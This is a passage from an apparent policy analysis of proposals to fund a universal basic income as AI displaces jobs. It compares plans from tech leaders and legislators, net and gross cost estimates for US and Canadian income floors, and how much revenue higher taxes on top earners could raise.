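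In 2021, Altman had already suggested a tax that companies could pay in their own stock. Mills (2025) developed this idea in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*. The tax would start only after six months of job disruption on a scale not seen since the Great Depression. Companies would then hand over up to 0.49% of their shares each quarter, or the equivalent in cash. A public fund would pay 60% of the proceeds to adults and 30% to the government, to replace lost tax revenue, and keep the remaining 10%. Mills calculates that each adult would receive $13,630 a year by 2050, in a scenario where 70% of working-age adults have no job.

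That amount depends heavily on the stock market. Mills assumes that the value of all American companies grows by 7% a year from $60 trillion in 2025, making it more than five times as large by 2050. At 4% growth, the same tax would pay each adult about $6,700.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" in a post quoted in Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026). According to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*, he reasons that robots will make goods so plentiful and cheap that everyone can live well. In the post, he gives neither an amount nor a tax to fund it. Growth might make high payments affordable, but the government would still have to collect, borrow or create the money.

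*A Plan for UHI (Universal High Income)*, a newsletter article from Metatrends, proposes leaving tax rates alone and funding payments with part of the extra profits that companies make because of AI. Two parents without work and their two children would receive roughly what a household at the 30th to 40th percentile has today. The government would have to estimate what each company would have earned without AI, which would be difficult.

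#### The companies' commercial interests

By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all preparing to go public, according to Fortune (2026), and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Offers of income support may calm voters and legislators at little immediate cost, especially if the support would begin only after unemployment became extreme. Lichtenberg quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". A critic in Tech Policy Press points out that the paper combines concern for poor communities with requests for energy subsidies and lighter regulation, which would help OpenAI expand. Predictions of mass displacement can also serve as advertising, since they imply that the companies' products can do almost any job.

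A commercial motive does not make a proposal wrong, and a higher capital gains tax could cost these executives a great deal. A better test is whether the companies support a specific tax on themselves. Anthropic writes that it is willing to pay its "fair share". Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 summary of the framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, commits $200 million to research on public policies and $150 million to a national fellowship programme, but does not endorse a specific tax.

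Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the AI taxes before Congress. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on its use of AI.

### What politicians have proposed

Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister and a former technology investor, said in January 2026 that industries lost to AI would need a soft landing, with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining. He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to fund it, according to Rogelberg's *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026). He named no payment amount or tax rate, and he was speaking about workers in threatened industries, so the payment might not be universal.

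In the United States, Representative Greg Casar would tax AI companies but spend the money on jobs. His *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would charge a large AI company 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and that developers use to bill customers. A company with $10 billion in revenue from AI services would owe $300 million, or more if it processed tokens worth over $15 billion, for example because it gave many away. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

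PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would send all its revenue to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in areas such as child care and housing. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week and health insurance. A person who could not take one would receive nothing, so this is not an income floor. Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), would use a charge on AI infrastructure to fund transition programmes that help people find work.

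A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna would pay $3,000 in its first year to everyone in a household with an income of $150,000 or less, whether or not AI destroys jobs (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*). A 5% yearly tax on the wealth of the country's 938 billionaires would fund the payment and, later, other programmes.

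Sanders has also proposed a one-time tax that would give the government half the shares of AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales, according to Zaretsky's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*. The U.S. Senate bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk as supporters of a public AI fund. This overstates their support, because the bill's quote from Musk is about cheques, and Anthropic's framework treats such a fund only as a possibility.

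Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress, wants an "AI Dividend". He told Semafor that government stakes in leading AI companies and a tax on tokens would fund direct payments, which would begin automatically when economic indicators crossed set levels.

| Proposal | Who receives it | How much | Who or what is taxed | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santens | Every adult and child | $375 a month | High incomes, capital gains and large fortunes, with existing benefits absorbed | Now |
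| Sanders and Khanna | People in households on $150,000 or less | $3,000 in the first year | Billionaires' wealth, 5% a year | Now |
| Mills | Adults, possibly only those in need | $13,630 a year by 2050 in his scenario | Company shares, up to 0.49% a quarter | After severe, lasting job losses |
| Amodei | A significant part of the workforce | No amount | "Relevant companies" or capital gains, no rate | After large, permanent job losses |
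| OpenAI's wealth fund | Every citizen | Depends on returns | AI companies would supply part of the money | No date |
| Musk | Everyone | "High", no amount | No tax named | No date |
| Stockwood | Workers in threatened industries | No amount | Technology companies, no rate | As industries shrink |
| Bores | Americans generally | No amount given to Semafor | AI tokens, plus returns on public stakes | When indicators cross set levels |
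| Casar | People hired into funded jobs | Wages, no cash floor | AI companies, from 2% of token value or 3% of revenue | Now, with rates rising with unemployment |

### Why charge high earners?

The simplest argument for taxing the rich is ability to pay. Someone with an income of $1 million a year can give up $50,000 and still have everything they need, while someone with $60,000 cannot. Supporters add that the richest people now pay less than their share. PERI's *Funding the Future While Reducing Inequality* cites research by the economist Emmanuel Saez and co-authors, who found that the 400 wealthiest Americans paid about 24% of their income in tax from 2018 to 2020, compared with 30% for the population as a whole and 45% for the people with the highest earnings from work.

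These figures support higher taxes on owners of large fortunes much more than on highly paid surgeons or lawyers. One reason for the gap, as the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) explains, is that American law taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $2 billion in a year owes no income tax on the gain if they keep the shares, and raising the top rate on wages would not change that. Taxing capital gains like wages would help only once the founder sold, which is why Santens and Sanders also want a wealth tax.

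Another argument is that the people who gain from automation should pay for its effects. If labour's share of income falls, most of the gains go to people who are already rich. Campaigners for the AI Pledge for Humanity add that AI companies trained their models on work that everyone helped to create, so everyone deserves a dividend. This argument supports taxing AI profits more clearly than taxing all high incomes, since a surgeon earning $500,000 may have gained nothing from AI.

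Mills has a good argument against taxing only AI companies. If AI becomes cheap, most of the profit may go to the businesses that use it, much as Amazon and Google gained more from the internet than the companies that sold bandwidth. A general tax on profits and capital gains would reach those profits in any industry, but it would also fall on investors who had gained nothing from AI.

Some supporters appeal to the self-interest of the rich. In January 2026 Amodei told billionaires that if they did not back a good tax on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", as quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argues that AI companies need customers who can afford their products. Both points give the rich as a group a reason to pay, but each billionaire would do better if only the others paid, so the argument supports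 a compulsory tax rather than voluntary donations.

Under Santens's plan, a single teacher on $50,000 would be about $2,400 a year better off. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, objects that doubling his taxes would not help a teacher in Queens, but that depends on how the government spends the money.

Self-interest may also become a weaker reason to pay over time. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that once the winners from AI know who they are, they may ask why they should pay for other people's problems. While nobody knows who will win, a tax on future gains works like insurance, and people may be more willing to agree to it. This strengthens the case for passing a tax law early and having it take effect only after large job losses, as Mills and Bores propose. Amodei and Anthropic would also wait for large job losses before paying a UBI, but they have not yet named a tax that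 Congress could pass in advance.

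## How much would a floor cost?

Paying every person in the United States $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, according to Dynan and colleagues. The payment would be slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone and less than two-thirds of the average Social Security pension. The federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the year to September 2026, according to Treasury figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The payments would therefore use up nearly all federal revenue, leaving little for pensions, health care, defence or interest.

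The United States has about 340 million residents, so every $1,000 a year paid to each of them adds $340 billion to the gross annual cost. Bourne estimates that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion, half the federal budget. That implies about 308 million recipients, so he seems to leave out some residents. Including everyone would bring the total to $4.1 trillion.

### From gross cost to net cost

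In a 2026 study, Jack Rossbach and Karl Widerquist of Georgetown University estimate a much lower cost for a poverty-level UBI, after subtracting what people would pay back in tax. In their example, each adult receives $16,000 a year, just above the 2024 official poverty line of $15,940 for a person living alone, and each child receives $8,000. The gross cost for 267 million adults and 73 million children is $4.86 trillion.

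They then imagine a 50% surtax on all of a household's other income, which stops at the household's break-even point. For a household with A adults, C children and other income Y,

net benefit = $16,000 × A + $8,000 × C − 0.5 × Y.

If the result is below zero, they count it as zero. A parent with one child would receive $24,000 in UBI and fare as follows:

| Other income | Surtax | Net benefit | Final income |
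|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| $36,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 | $42,000 |
| $48,000 | $24,000 | $0 | $48,000 |

This family breaks even at $48,000. If the parent earned $100,000, the family would still pay $24,000 in surtax and receive $24,000 in UBI. A single person breaks even at $32,000, and a couple with two children at $96,000.

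Rossbach and Widerquist apply the formula to each household in the Census Bureau's survey of 2024 incomes, multiply each result by the number of American households it represents, and add up the positive results. About 50 million households with 130 million people would gain a total of $783.7 billion, or 2.67% of GDP, which is about a sixth of the gross cost. By comparison, defence takes about 3.5% of GDP and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, about 2.5%, according to *Is Universal Basic Income More Affordable Than You Think?*, a summary of the study from the American basic-income network USBIG.

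The rest of the $4.86 trillion goes back to the government. Households above their break-even points receive about $3.05 trillion and return all of it. The households that gain receive $1.81 trillion and return $1.03 trillion through the surtax on their other income.

Rossbach and Widerquist calculate the net cost separately for each household. When they use the average household in each income bracket instead, their estimate is too low, at $607 billion. A single person on $40,000 would pay $20,000 in surtax and receive $16,000, and the $4,000 difference would wrongly reduce the total. The averages also miss the gains of large families on higher incomes. A couple with two children and $90,000 still gains $3,000, although the average household stops gaining at about $70,000. Households with $70,000 or more account for $112.5 billion of the net cost.

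### Why a larger payment costs disproportionately more

Rossbach and Widerquist also estimate the cost of paying $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, about one and a half times the poverty line. The gross cost rises by half, to $7.3 trillion, about as much as all current federal spending. The net cost rises to $1.93 trillion, or 6.59% of GDP, almost two and a half times the net cost of the smaller payment.

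The net cost of a floor grows faster than the payment because a larger payment also raises the break-even point. A single person with $30,000 of other income gains $1,000 under the smaller payment and $9,000 under the larger one, while someone with $40,000 gains nothing under the smaller payment and $4,000 under the larger one. About 75 million households would gain under the larger payment, compared with 50 million under the smaller one.

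The cost also depends on whether the payment rises with the country's income. In 2024 dollars, the poverty-level UBI would have had a net cost of $756 billion in 1967, almost the same as now. Because the economy has more than tripled since then, the cost has fallen from 9.35% of GDP to 2.67%. Rossbach and Widerquist conclude that a UBI is becoming steadily more affordable, but this is true only of a payment that buys the same amount each year. European governments usually measure poverty against the typical income, and they accept that a payment tied to such a measure would probably not have become cheaper as quickly.

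### What is missing from the $784 billion

USBIG describes the estimate as a lower limit on the cost under specific assumptions and warns that it is not a complete budget plan. The estimate omits several items that could raise it substantially.

#### The taxes that would pay for it

Because the surtax stops at the break-even point, the government would have to cover the $784 billion with other taxes, spending cuts or borrowing. This amount is about 15% of current federal revenue and nearly six times what Santens expects to raise from higher income tax rates. Borrowing all of it would have raised the 2026 deficit from $1.99 trillion to about $2.8 trillion.

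Rossbach and Widerquist suggest taxes on land, pollution, capital gains and wealth, and cuts to parts of the defence budget, but they do not estimate how much any of these would raise or save.

#### Collecting the take-back

If the government paid everyone first, it would have to collect about $4.1 trillion in surtax, equal to three-quarters of its present revenue. Rossbach and Widerquist assume that it collects every dollar. If people avoided or evaded 5% of the surtax, the net cost would rise by about $200 billion, or a quarter.

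A negative income tax would reduce this risk because households well above the break-even point would neither receive nor repay anything. The tax office would still need to know every recipient's income.

Running costs are much smaller. Rossbach and Widerquist take Social Security's rate of 0.7% as a guide and leave running costs out of their main estimate as negligible. Applied to the net cost, that rate would add about $5 billion. But an office that paid everyone would handle the gross amount, and 0.7% of that is about $34 billion.

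#### Existing benefits

The survey's income figures include Social Security pensions and other government benefits, so the imaginary surtax applies to these too. A retired person living on $16,000 of benefits would receive another $16,000 and pay $8,000 in surtax, ending up with $24,000. If the government exempted benefits, the same person would have $32,000, and the net cost of their UBI would double from $8,000 to $16,000. Rossbach and Widerquist do not estimate what this exemption would add to the national cost. But a government could save money by ending benefits that the UBI made unnecessary.

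Capping the combined rate of the surtax and existing taxes would raise the net cost. Rossbach and Widerquist leave the cost of a 50% cap to future research.

#### How workers and employers would react

The calculation uses 2024 incomes, so it leaves out any drop in work that a UBI might cause. The households that gain have about $2.1 trillion of other income, and the surtax takes half of it. Each 1% fall in that income from people working less would add about $10 billion to the net cost, and the government would also lose some ordinary tax. A 10% fall would add about $100 billion, so only a large decline in work would change the estimate much.

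Rossbach and Widerquist expect the UBI to raise wages in the worst jobs, because people could afford to refuse them. Higher wages would reduce the UBI's net cost, but employers might also respond by automating those jobs, which would increase it.

#### Who counts as one household

The payment goes to individuals, but Rossbach and Widerquist apply the surtax to the combined income of each household, because the survey reports income that way. A 25-year-old without earnings who lives with parents on $150,000 therefore adds nothing to the net cost. If the government taxed each adult separately, the 25-year-old would keep the full $16,000, as would a husband or wife without earnings. A Canadian cost estimate suggests that the choice between taxing households and individuals could affect the cost more than how people react to the policy.

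### An official estimate from Canada

The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *A Distributional Analysis of a National Guaranteed Basic Income* (2025) estimates the cost of a national floor that works like a negative income tax. A single person with no other income would receive C$21,903 a year and a couple C$30,975. The payment would fall by 50 cents for each dollar of other income. Disabled people would receive another C$7,355, whatever their income. The design follows a trial that Ontario began in 2017.

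A Canadian floor would cost C$107 billion in 2025 if officials assessed a couple and their children under 18 as one family, so that an adult child living at home could claim the full amount separately. It would cost C$53 billion if officials counted all relatives at the same address as one family. Rossbach and Widerquist count even unrelated housemates together, so their American estimate resembles the cheaper Canadian version. An American floor that assessed couples or individuals would cost more, though not necessarily twice as much, because the two countries differ in how many adults live with relatives and in how generous the payments would be.

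The Canadian report uses "gross" and "net" differently. Its "gross" cost of C$107 billion already subtracts the 50% take-back, so it corresponds to the American net cost. Its "net" cost also subtracts the money raised by ending many tax credits and reducing the amount that people can earn tax-free.

The Parliamentary Budget Officer expects the floor to reduce total hours worked by 1.4% in the more expensive version, at a cost of C$5.0 billion, and by 1.1% in the cheaper one, at a cost of C$3.6 billion. It cautions that these may be lower limits, because other researchers assume that people respond more strongly to taxes and benefits. The choice of family definition makes a much larger difference, C$54 billion.

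The cheaper version would also reduce poverty more, by 40% instead of 34%, because it would need smaller tax increases. Neither version would end poverty, whereas Rossbach and Widerquist expect their UBI to cut the American rate from 10.6% to about zero. The results differ partly because Rossbach and Widerquist leave existing benefits in place and need no one to pay for the UBI, while the Canadian estimate includes the credits people would lose to fund the floor. Canada's poverty line is also higher, at about C$60,000 for a family in Toronto.

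### Why critics prefer the gross cost

Matt Weidinger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Small-Dollar Demonstration Projects* (2024) that a national guaranteed income would require enormous new taxes or debt. He points to the cheques that the government sent to about 85% of households in 2020 and 2021, which cost $859 billion. The bills that contained them added their whole cost to federal deficits.

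This precedent is a good reason to take the gross cost seriously. Voters like payments more than taxes, and the net cost is correct only if Congress passes both the UBI and the surtax. If it approved the UBI and then dropped the surtax, the government would have to borrow $4.86 trillion or find it elsewhere.

Rossbach and Widerquist reply that the gross cost is not a cost in any meaningful sense, because most of the money returns to the government from the same people who received it. They are right that a household that receives $24,000 and pays back $24,000 in taxes has lost nothing, but they assume that the government can collect $4.1 trillion without difficulty.

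Gross cost is a misleading way to compare plans, because the gross cost of a plan that reduces payments as income rises already excludes most of the money it takes back. The plans Weidinger compares cost from $380 billion to $6 trillion a year. The cheapest is Representative Rashida Tlaib's BOOST Act, which would pay people on lower incomes $250 a month. The most expensive is a 2020 bill from Kamala Harris, then a senator, for $2,000 a month during the pandemic. He also discusses plans from researchers at the New School, a university in New York, and from the law professors Miranda Perry Fleischer and Daniel Hemel.

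| Plan | Yearly payment | Yearly cost | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOST Act | $3,000 per person, up to $6,000 per household | $380 billion | After payments shrink with income |
| Rossbach and Widerquist | $16,000 per adult, $8,000 per child | $784 billion | Net |
| New School | Up to $12,500 per adult, $4,500 per child | $876 billion | After payments shrink with income |
| Fleischer and Hemel | $6,000 per person | $1.8 trillion | Gross |
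| Yang | $12,000 per adult | $2.8 trillion | Gross |
| Dynan and colleagues' example | $15,000 per person | Over $5 trillion | Gross |
| Harris | $24,000 for most people | About $6 trillion | Gross, without the highest earners |

Fleischer and Hemel's plan appears to cost twice as much as the New School's, yet it pays each adult less than half as much. Fleischer and Hemel's $1.8 trillion includes all payments to the middle class and the rich, while the New School researchers count only what people would keep after the payment shrinks as their income rises.

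The New School plan costs more than Rossbach and Widerquist's, although it pays less, because it takes the money back more slowly as income rises. A single adult would receive the full amount up to an income of $10,000 and lose it gradually until $50,000, a take-back rate of about 31%. The break-even point is $50,000 instead of $32,000, so many more people would receive something. The estimates were also made a few years apart.

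The net cost is the right figure for comparing a UBI with a negative income tax or with defence spending. The gross cost is more useful for judging how much new tax Congress would have to pass and the tax office would have to collect.

### How job losses would change the cost

Job losses would not change the gross cost of a UBI, because people with jobs already receive it. They would raise the net cost by reducing the tax collected to offset the payments. In Rossbach and Widerquist's model, a single adult with an income of $60,000 pays $16,000 of surtax, which cancels the payment. If that person lost all income except the UBI, the government would collect no surtax, and the net cost would rise by $16,000.

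In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of permanent displacement, AI would leave about 10 million Americans out of work. If all of them were single adults who had earned more than $32,000 and now had no income, they would add $160 billion a year to the net cost, raising it by about a fifth to $944 billion. At $16 billion per million people, the original estimate would double if about 49 million people, 29% of the labour force, were in this position. If everyone in the country lost all their other income, the net cost would equal the gross cost.

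The $160 billion is too high if many of the 10 million live with someone who works. If a couple without children earn $50,000 each and one of them loses their job, their remaining income is below the household's break-even point of $64,000. They receive $32,000 and pay $25,000 in surtax, so the job loss adds $7,000 to the net cost, compared with $16,000 if each adult were surtaxed separately. Low earners who lose their jobs would also add less than $16,000. A single person earning $20,000 already receives $6,000 more than they pay in surtax, so losing that job adds $10,000.

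If AI lowered wages, a floor could cost more even if unemployment did not rise. A single worker who moved from a $50,000 job to a $20,000 one would add $6,000 to the cost, so 30 million such moves would add $180 billion, more than if 10 million people lost all their income.

The Great Recession gives a rough idea of how a bad labour market affects the cost of a floor. In 2024 dollars, the net cost of Rossbach and Widerquist's UBI would have been $809 billion in 2005 and $946 billion in 2010, an increase of 17%, partly because the population grew. In Canada, the Parliamentary Budget Officer forecast in 2021 that its floor would cost C$90 billion in 2025. It later raised this to C$107 billion because prices had risen faster than it expected and the earnings of low-income families had risen more slowly.

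These figures exclude the ordinary taxes that displaced workers would stop paying. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* that automation would worsen public finances in the European Union at current tax rates if public services kept up with demand, even without extra benefits for displaced workers.

Economic growth would make the floor easier to afford. Dynan and colleagues assume that the economy in their displacement scenario ends up 35% larger than it would otherwise be. In an economy 35% larger than today's, a net cost of $944 billion would be about 2.4% of GDP, compared with 2.67% without displacement. But all the extra income in that scenario goes to owners of capital, so the government would have to tax them to benefit from it.

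A worker who had earned $60,000 might also find $16,000 a poor replacement. Paying the larger amount of $24,000 to 10 million single adults who had earned more than $48,000 would add $240 billion to the net cost of $1.93 trillion. The total would be about $2.2 trillion a year, or 5.5% of the larger economy.

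## How much could higher taxes on high incomes raise?

A poverty-level floor in the United States would cost a net $783.7 billion a year. Taxpayers in the top 1% reported four times that much income for 2023, the latest year for which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published figures. The table gives their income and federal income tax, based on a summary by the Tax Foundation, an American think tank.

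| Group | Tax returns | Income | Share of all income | Federal income tax | Average tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.5 million | $3.135 trillion | 20.6% | $823 billion | 26.3% |
| Top 5% | 7.7 million | $5.535 trillion | 36.4% | $1.27 trillion | 23.0% |
| All taxpayers | 153 million | $15.2 trillion | 100% | $2.14 trillion | 14.1% |

How much more tax people with high incomes could pay depends on how much of their income a new rate would reach and on what they would do to avoid it. Whether they already pay a fair share is a separate question. The top 1% paid 38% of all federal income tax and the top 5% paid 59%, though these figures leave out payroll and sales taxes, which take a larger share of ordinary incomes. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026), the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argues that the tax code has become more progressive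 even as Congress has cut top rates.

### The rate that raises the most money

Economists use the elasticity of taxable income, e, to measure how people respond to higher tax rates. It is the percentage by which reported income falls when the after-tax share of an extra dollar falls by 1%. If the marginal tax rate rises from 40% to 50%, a high earner keeps 50 cents of the next dollar instead of 60, a drop of about 18% measured from the midpoint. They would report about 4.5% less income if e is 0.25, and about 9% less if e is 0.5.

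People can report less income in response to higher taxes without working less. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Costing personal income tax changes* (2024) points out many ways to do so. For example, they can move away, put off selling shares, or take their pay in a form that is taxed less.

The other number is the Pareto parameter, a, which describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. The average income above any high threshold is roughly a fixed multiple of that threshold, a/(a − 1). The average is three times the threshold if a = 1.5 and one and a half times if a = 3, so a higher a means fewer very large incomes. A top tax rate applies only to the part of each income above the threshold, which is 1/a of the group's total income, or two-thirds if a = 1.5. The IRS figures fit a = 1.5 well. With that value, the top 5% should have 1.71 times as much income as the top 1%, and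 they actually have 1.77 times as much.

Let τ be the tax rate on income above a threshold z*, and z the average income of the people above it. If the government raises τ by one point, the average person owes 1% of (z − z*) more. But they also report less income, by e × z × 1%/(1 − τ), and the government loses τ on each of those missing dollars. Revenue stops growing when the loss equals the gain:

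z − z* = e × z × τ/(1 − τ).

Dividing both sides by z turns the left side into 1/a, and solving for τ gives

τ = 1/(1 + a × e).

Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez popularized this formula in 2011. With a = 1.5, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 73% if e = 0.25 and 57% if e = 0.5. This rate combines all taxes on an extra dollar, including state income, payroll and sales taxes, so the corresponding federal income tax rate would be well below 73%.

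Most of the disagreement is about e. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer notes that published estimates vary widely, and uses 0.1 for the country's three lowest tax brackets, 0.2 for the fourth and 0.38 for the top one. With a = 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.38, the revenue-maximizing rate is 64%. Tax law also affects e, because people respond less when they have fewer loopholes to move income into. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, expect technology to affect e too, since automation could make it easier for people and capital to move abroad but could also improve the reporting of income.

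The formula finds the rate that raises the most revenue, which is the best rate only if an extra dollar for a rich person has no social value. It also omits businesses that are never started and the wages they would have paid, effects that may take decades to appear. Bastani and Waldenström warn that overly progressive taxes and UBI schemes could weaken work incentives, growth and households' long-term welfare. Even someone who dismisses these concerns should prefer a rate below the peak, because the last few percentage points raise almost no revenue.

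### What ten more points would raise

Suppose people have $3 trillion of income above some threshold, and the combined rate on it rises from 40% to 50%. On paper this raises $300 billion a year. The share that disappears as people report less is a × e × τ/(1 − τ). At the middle rate of 45%, with a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, that is

1.5 × 0.25 × 0.45/0.55 = 0.31.

About $208 billion is left, roughly a quarter of the floor's net cost.

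The official figures give a smaller sum for the top 1%. The group's total income is $3.135 trillion, but a top rate would apply to only two-thirds of it, or $2.09 trillion. Average income per return in the group is $2.05 million, which implies a threshold of about $683,000. The table repeats the calculation for the top 1% and the top 5%.

| Who pays ten more points | Income above the threshold | Raised on paper | Raised if e = 0.25 | Raised if e = 0.5 |
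|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | $3 trillion | $300 billion | $208 billion | $116 billion |
| Top 1% (above about $683,000) | $2.09 trillion | $209 billion | $145 billion | $81 billion |
| Top 5% (above about $241,000) | $3.69 trillion | $369 billion | $256 billion | $143 billion |

With the lower elasticity, higher taxes on the top 1% would cover less than a fifth of the net cost, and higher taxes on the top 5% about a third. These estimates use 2023 incomes, and today's are higher. But the incomes include capital gains, and shareholders can usually choose which year to sell, so the response to a higher rate on gains may be stronger than e = 0.25 suggests.

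Congress could raise the rate by more than ten points. If e is 0.25 and the combined rate on the top 1% rose from 40% to 73%, the income they reported above the threshold would shrink by about a quarter, to $1.55 trillion. Revenue from it would rise from $836 billion to $1.13 trillion. That gain of about $295 billion is the largest possible from this tax, and it would cover 38% of the net cost. If e is 0.5, the largest possible gain is $92 billion.

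### What real increases have raised

In 2022 Massachusetts voters approved a 4% surtax on household income above about $1.1 million. The state collected $3.38 billion from it in the year to June 2026, 13% more than the year before, CommonWealth Beacon reports. Officials had originally expected $1.2 billion a year. Raise Up Massachusetts, the coalition behind the surtax, cites the result as proof that multi-millionaires did not leave the state.

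The total rules out a mass departure of the people who pay the surtax, but we can't tell from it how many left, because the incomes of those who stayed were also rising. According to the Massachusetts Department of Revenue (2026), the surtax brought in 41% more than the state had budgeted for the year, and the state's capital gains tax brought in 38% more. The most likely reason for both is a strong stock market. The state's Healey-Driscoll Administration calls the surtax "volatile" and budgets cautiously for it. An income floor has to pay people every month, and a market crash could cut revenue from the rich just as more people lost their jobs.

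Washington State, which had no general income tax, has gone further. It began with a 7% tax on large capital gains, which voters kept by 63.2% to 36.8% in an early count in 2024, according to Deng's *Washington’s capital gains tax survives repeal effort*. In March 2026 the governor signed a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million. It will apply to about 30,000 people from 2028, with the first payments due in 2029, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington State Millionaires’ Tax Spared From Voter Referendum* (2026). An initiative to repeal it failed in November. This was the first time since 1932 that Washingtonians had voted for an income tax, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026). A court challenge could still stop the tax, according to Bramwell's *Voters Upheld Washington ‘Millionaires Tax.’ Will Courts Do the Same?*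 (2026).

The state expects more than $3 billion a year, or about $100,000 from each person affected. The Washington Research Council's *Income tax would increase revenues by more than $3 billion a year* quotes the official assumption that none of them will reduce their taxable income. That is optimistic, but the error would be small for the state. With a = 1.5, e = 0.25 and a middle rate of 45%, Washington's top earners would report about $2 billion less income. The state would lose 9.9% of that, or $0.2 billion, while the federal government, which taxes the same income at 37%, would lose about $0.75 billion. A state tax can therefore raise nearly as much as expected because the federal government bears most of the revenue loss from people's reactions. A national tax would have no other government to absorb that loss.

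Moving to avoid taxes should be a smaller problem for a federal tax increase than for a state one. A rich family can leave Massachusetts for New Hampshire and keep its friends and its business. Leaving the country is harder, and the United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad.

High earners can easily change when they receive income, whichever level of government taxes it. Britain's tax authority estimated that they moved £16 billion to £18 billion of income into the year before the top income tax rate rose from 40% to 50% in April 2010. A new top rate can therefore raise little in its first year even if it raises a reasonable amount later. Business owners can also permanently relabel income, for example by leaving profits in a company instead of drawing a salary. A government can limit this by taxing salaries, dividends and capital gains alike, as Santens proposes.

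#### New top brackets in Canada

Don Davies, a Canadian MP, has proposed new federal brackets above C$500,000, C$750,000 and C$1 million, each with a rate one point above the one below it (House of Commons of Canada's *M-24 Federal income tax brackets* (2026)). Someone with a taxable income of C$2 million would pay C$37,500 more a year, less than 2% of that income. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Cost Estimates* (2026) include a September costing of the motion, which covers five years from January 2027 and allows for changes in behaviour.

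In an earlier proposal, Davies told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada in October 2025 that a 37% bracket above C$1 million would raise an estimated C$1.3 billion that year from about 43,000 people. That would pay for about 2.5% of the cheaper version of Canada's guaranteed income, which would cost C$53 billion. Canada's top earners could pay more than that, but the returns shrink quickly. With an elasticity of 0.38 and a = 1.5, if their combined rate were already 53%, the government would lose almost two-thirds of the revenue that any further increase would raise if incomes didn't change.

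### Do the gains of the very rich escape tax?

All these estimates start from income reported to the tax office. Much of the growth in the largest fortunes is never reported, because owners report a gain only when they sell. If they die first, their heirs can treat the value at death as the purchase price, and nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain, though estate tax may apply.

When Saez, Gabriel Zucman and their co-authors calculated the tax rate of 24% for the 400 wealthiest Americans, they counted the profits of the businesses that these people own as income, including profits not paid out, but not rising share prices. Even on reported income, rates dip at the very top. The average federal income tax rate on the 1,531 returns with more than $78.6 million of income in 2023 was 23.61%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Kiplinger Tax Letter Reveals the Top 0.001% of Earners* (2026),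 compared with 26.3% for the top 1% as a whole. If these taxpayers' income averages three times the threshold, raising their rate to 26.3% would yield only about $10 billion a year. Taxing the income that they do not have to report could raise more.

The law professors Zachary Liscow and Edward Fox find that the income tax already reaches most of the economic income, including unrealised gains, of the wealthiest 1% of households. They also find that these households borrow little compared with their gains, although a popular account says the rich live on untaxed loans. These findings can be consistent with Saez and Zucman's figure, because Liscow and Fox study more than a million households and Saez and Zucman's figure covers only 400. The wealthiest 1% includes dentists with large houses and pension funds as well as founders of technology companies, but only the founders are likely to have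 billions of dollars of untaxed gains. A tax on unrealised gains would therefore fall heavily on only a few people, and its revenue would depend on how they responded.

#### California's billionaire tax

California came close to testing this in 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged every resident worth $1 billion or more a one-time 5% of their net worth, most of it for health care. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains that the tax would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026, months before the vote, so that people couldn't avoid it by moving away afterwards. Because it would have applied to a person's whole net worth, not just the part above $1 billion, it would have phased in between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. Someone worth $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, so the tax would have taken an average of 55 cents of each extra dollar within that band.

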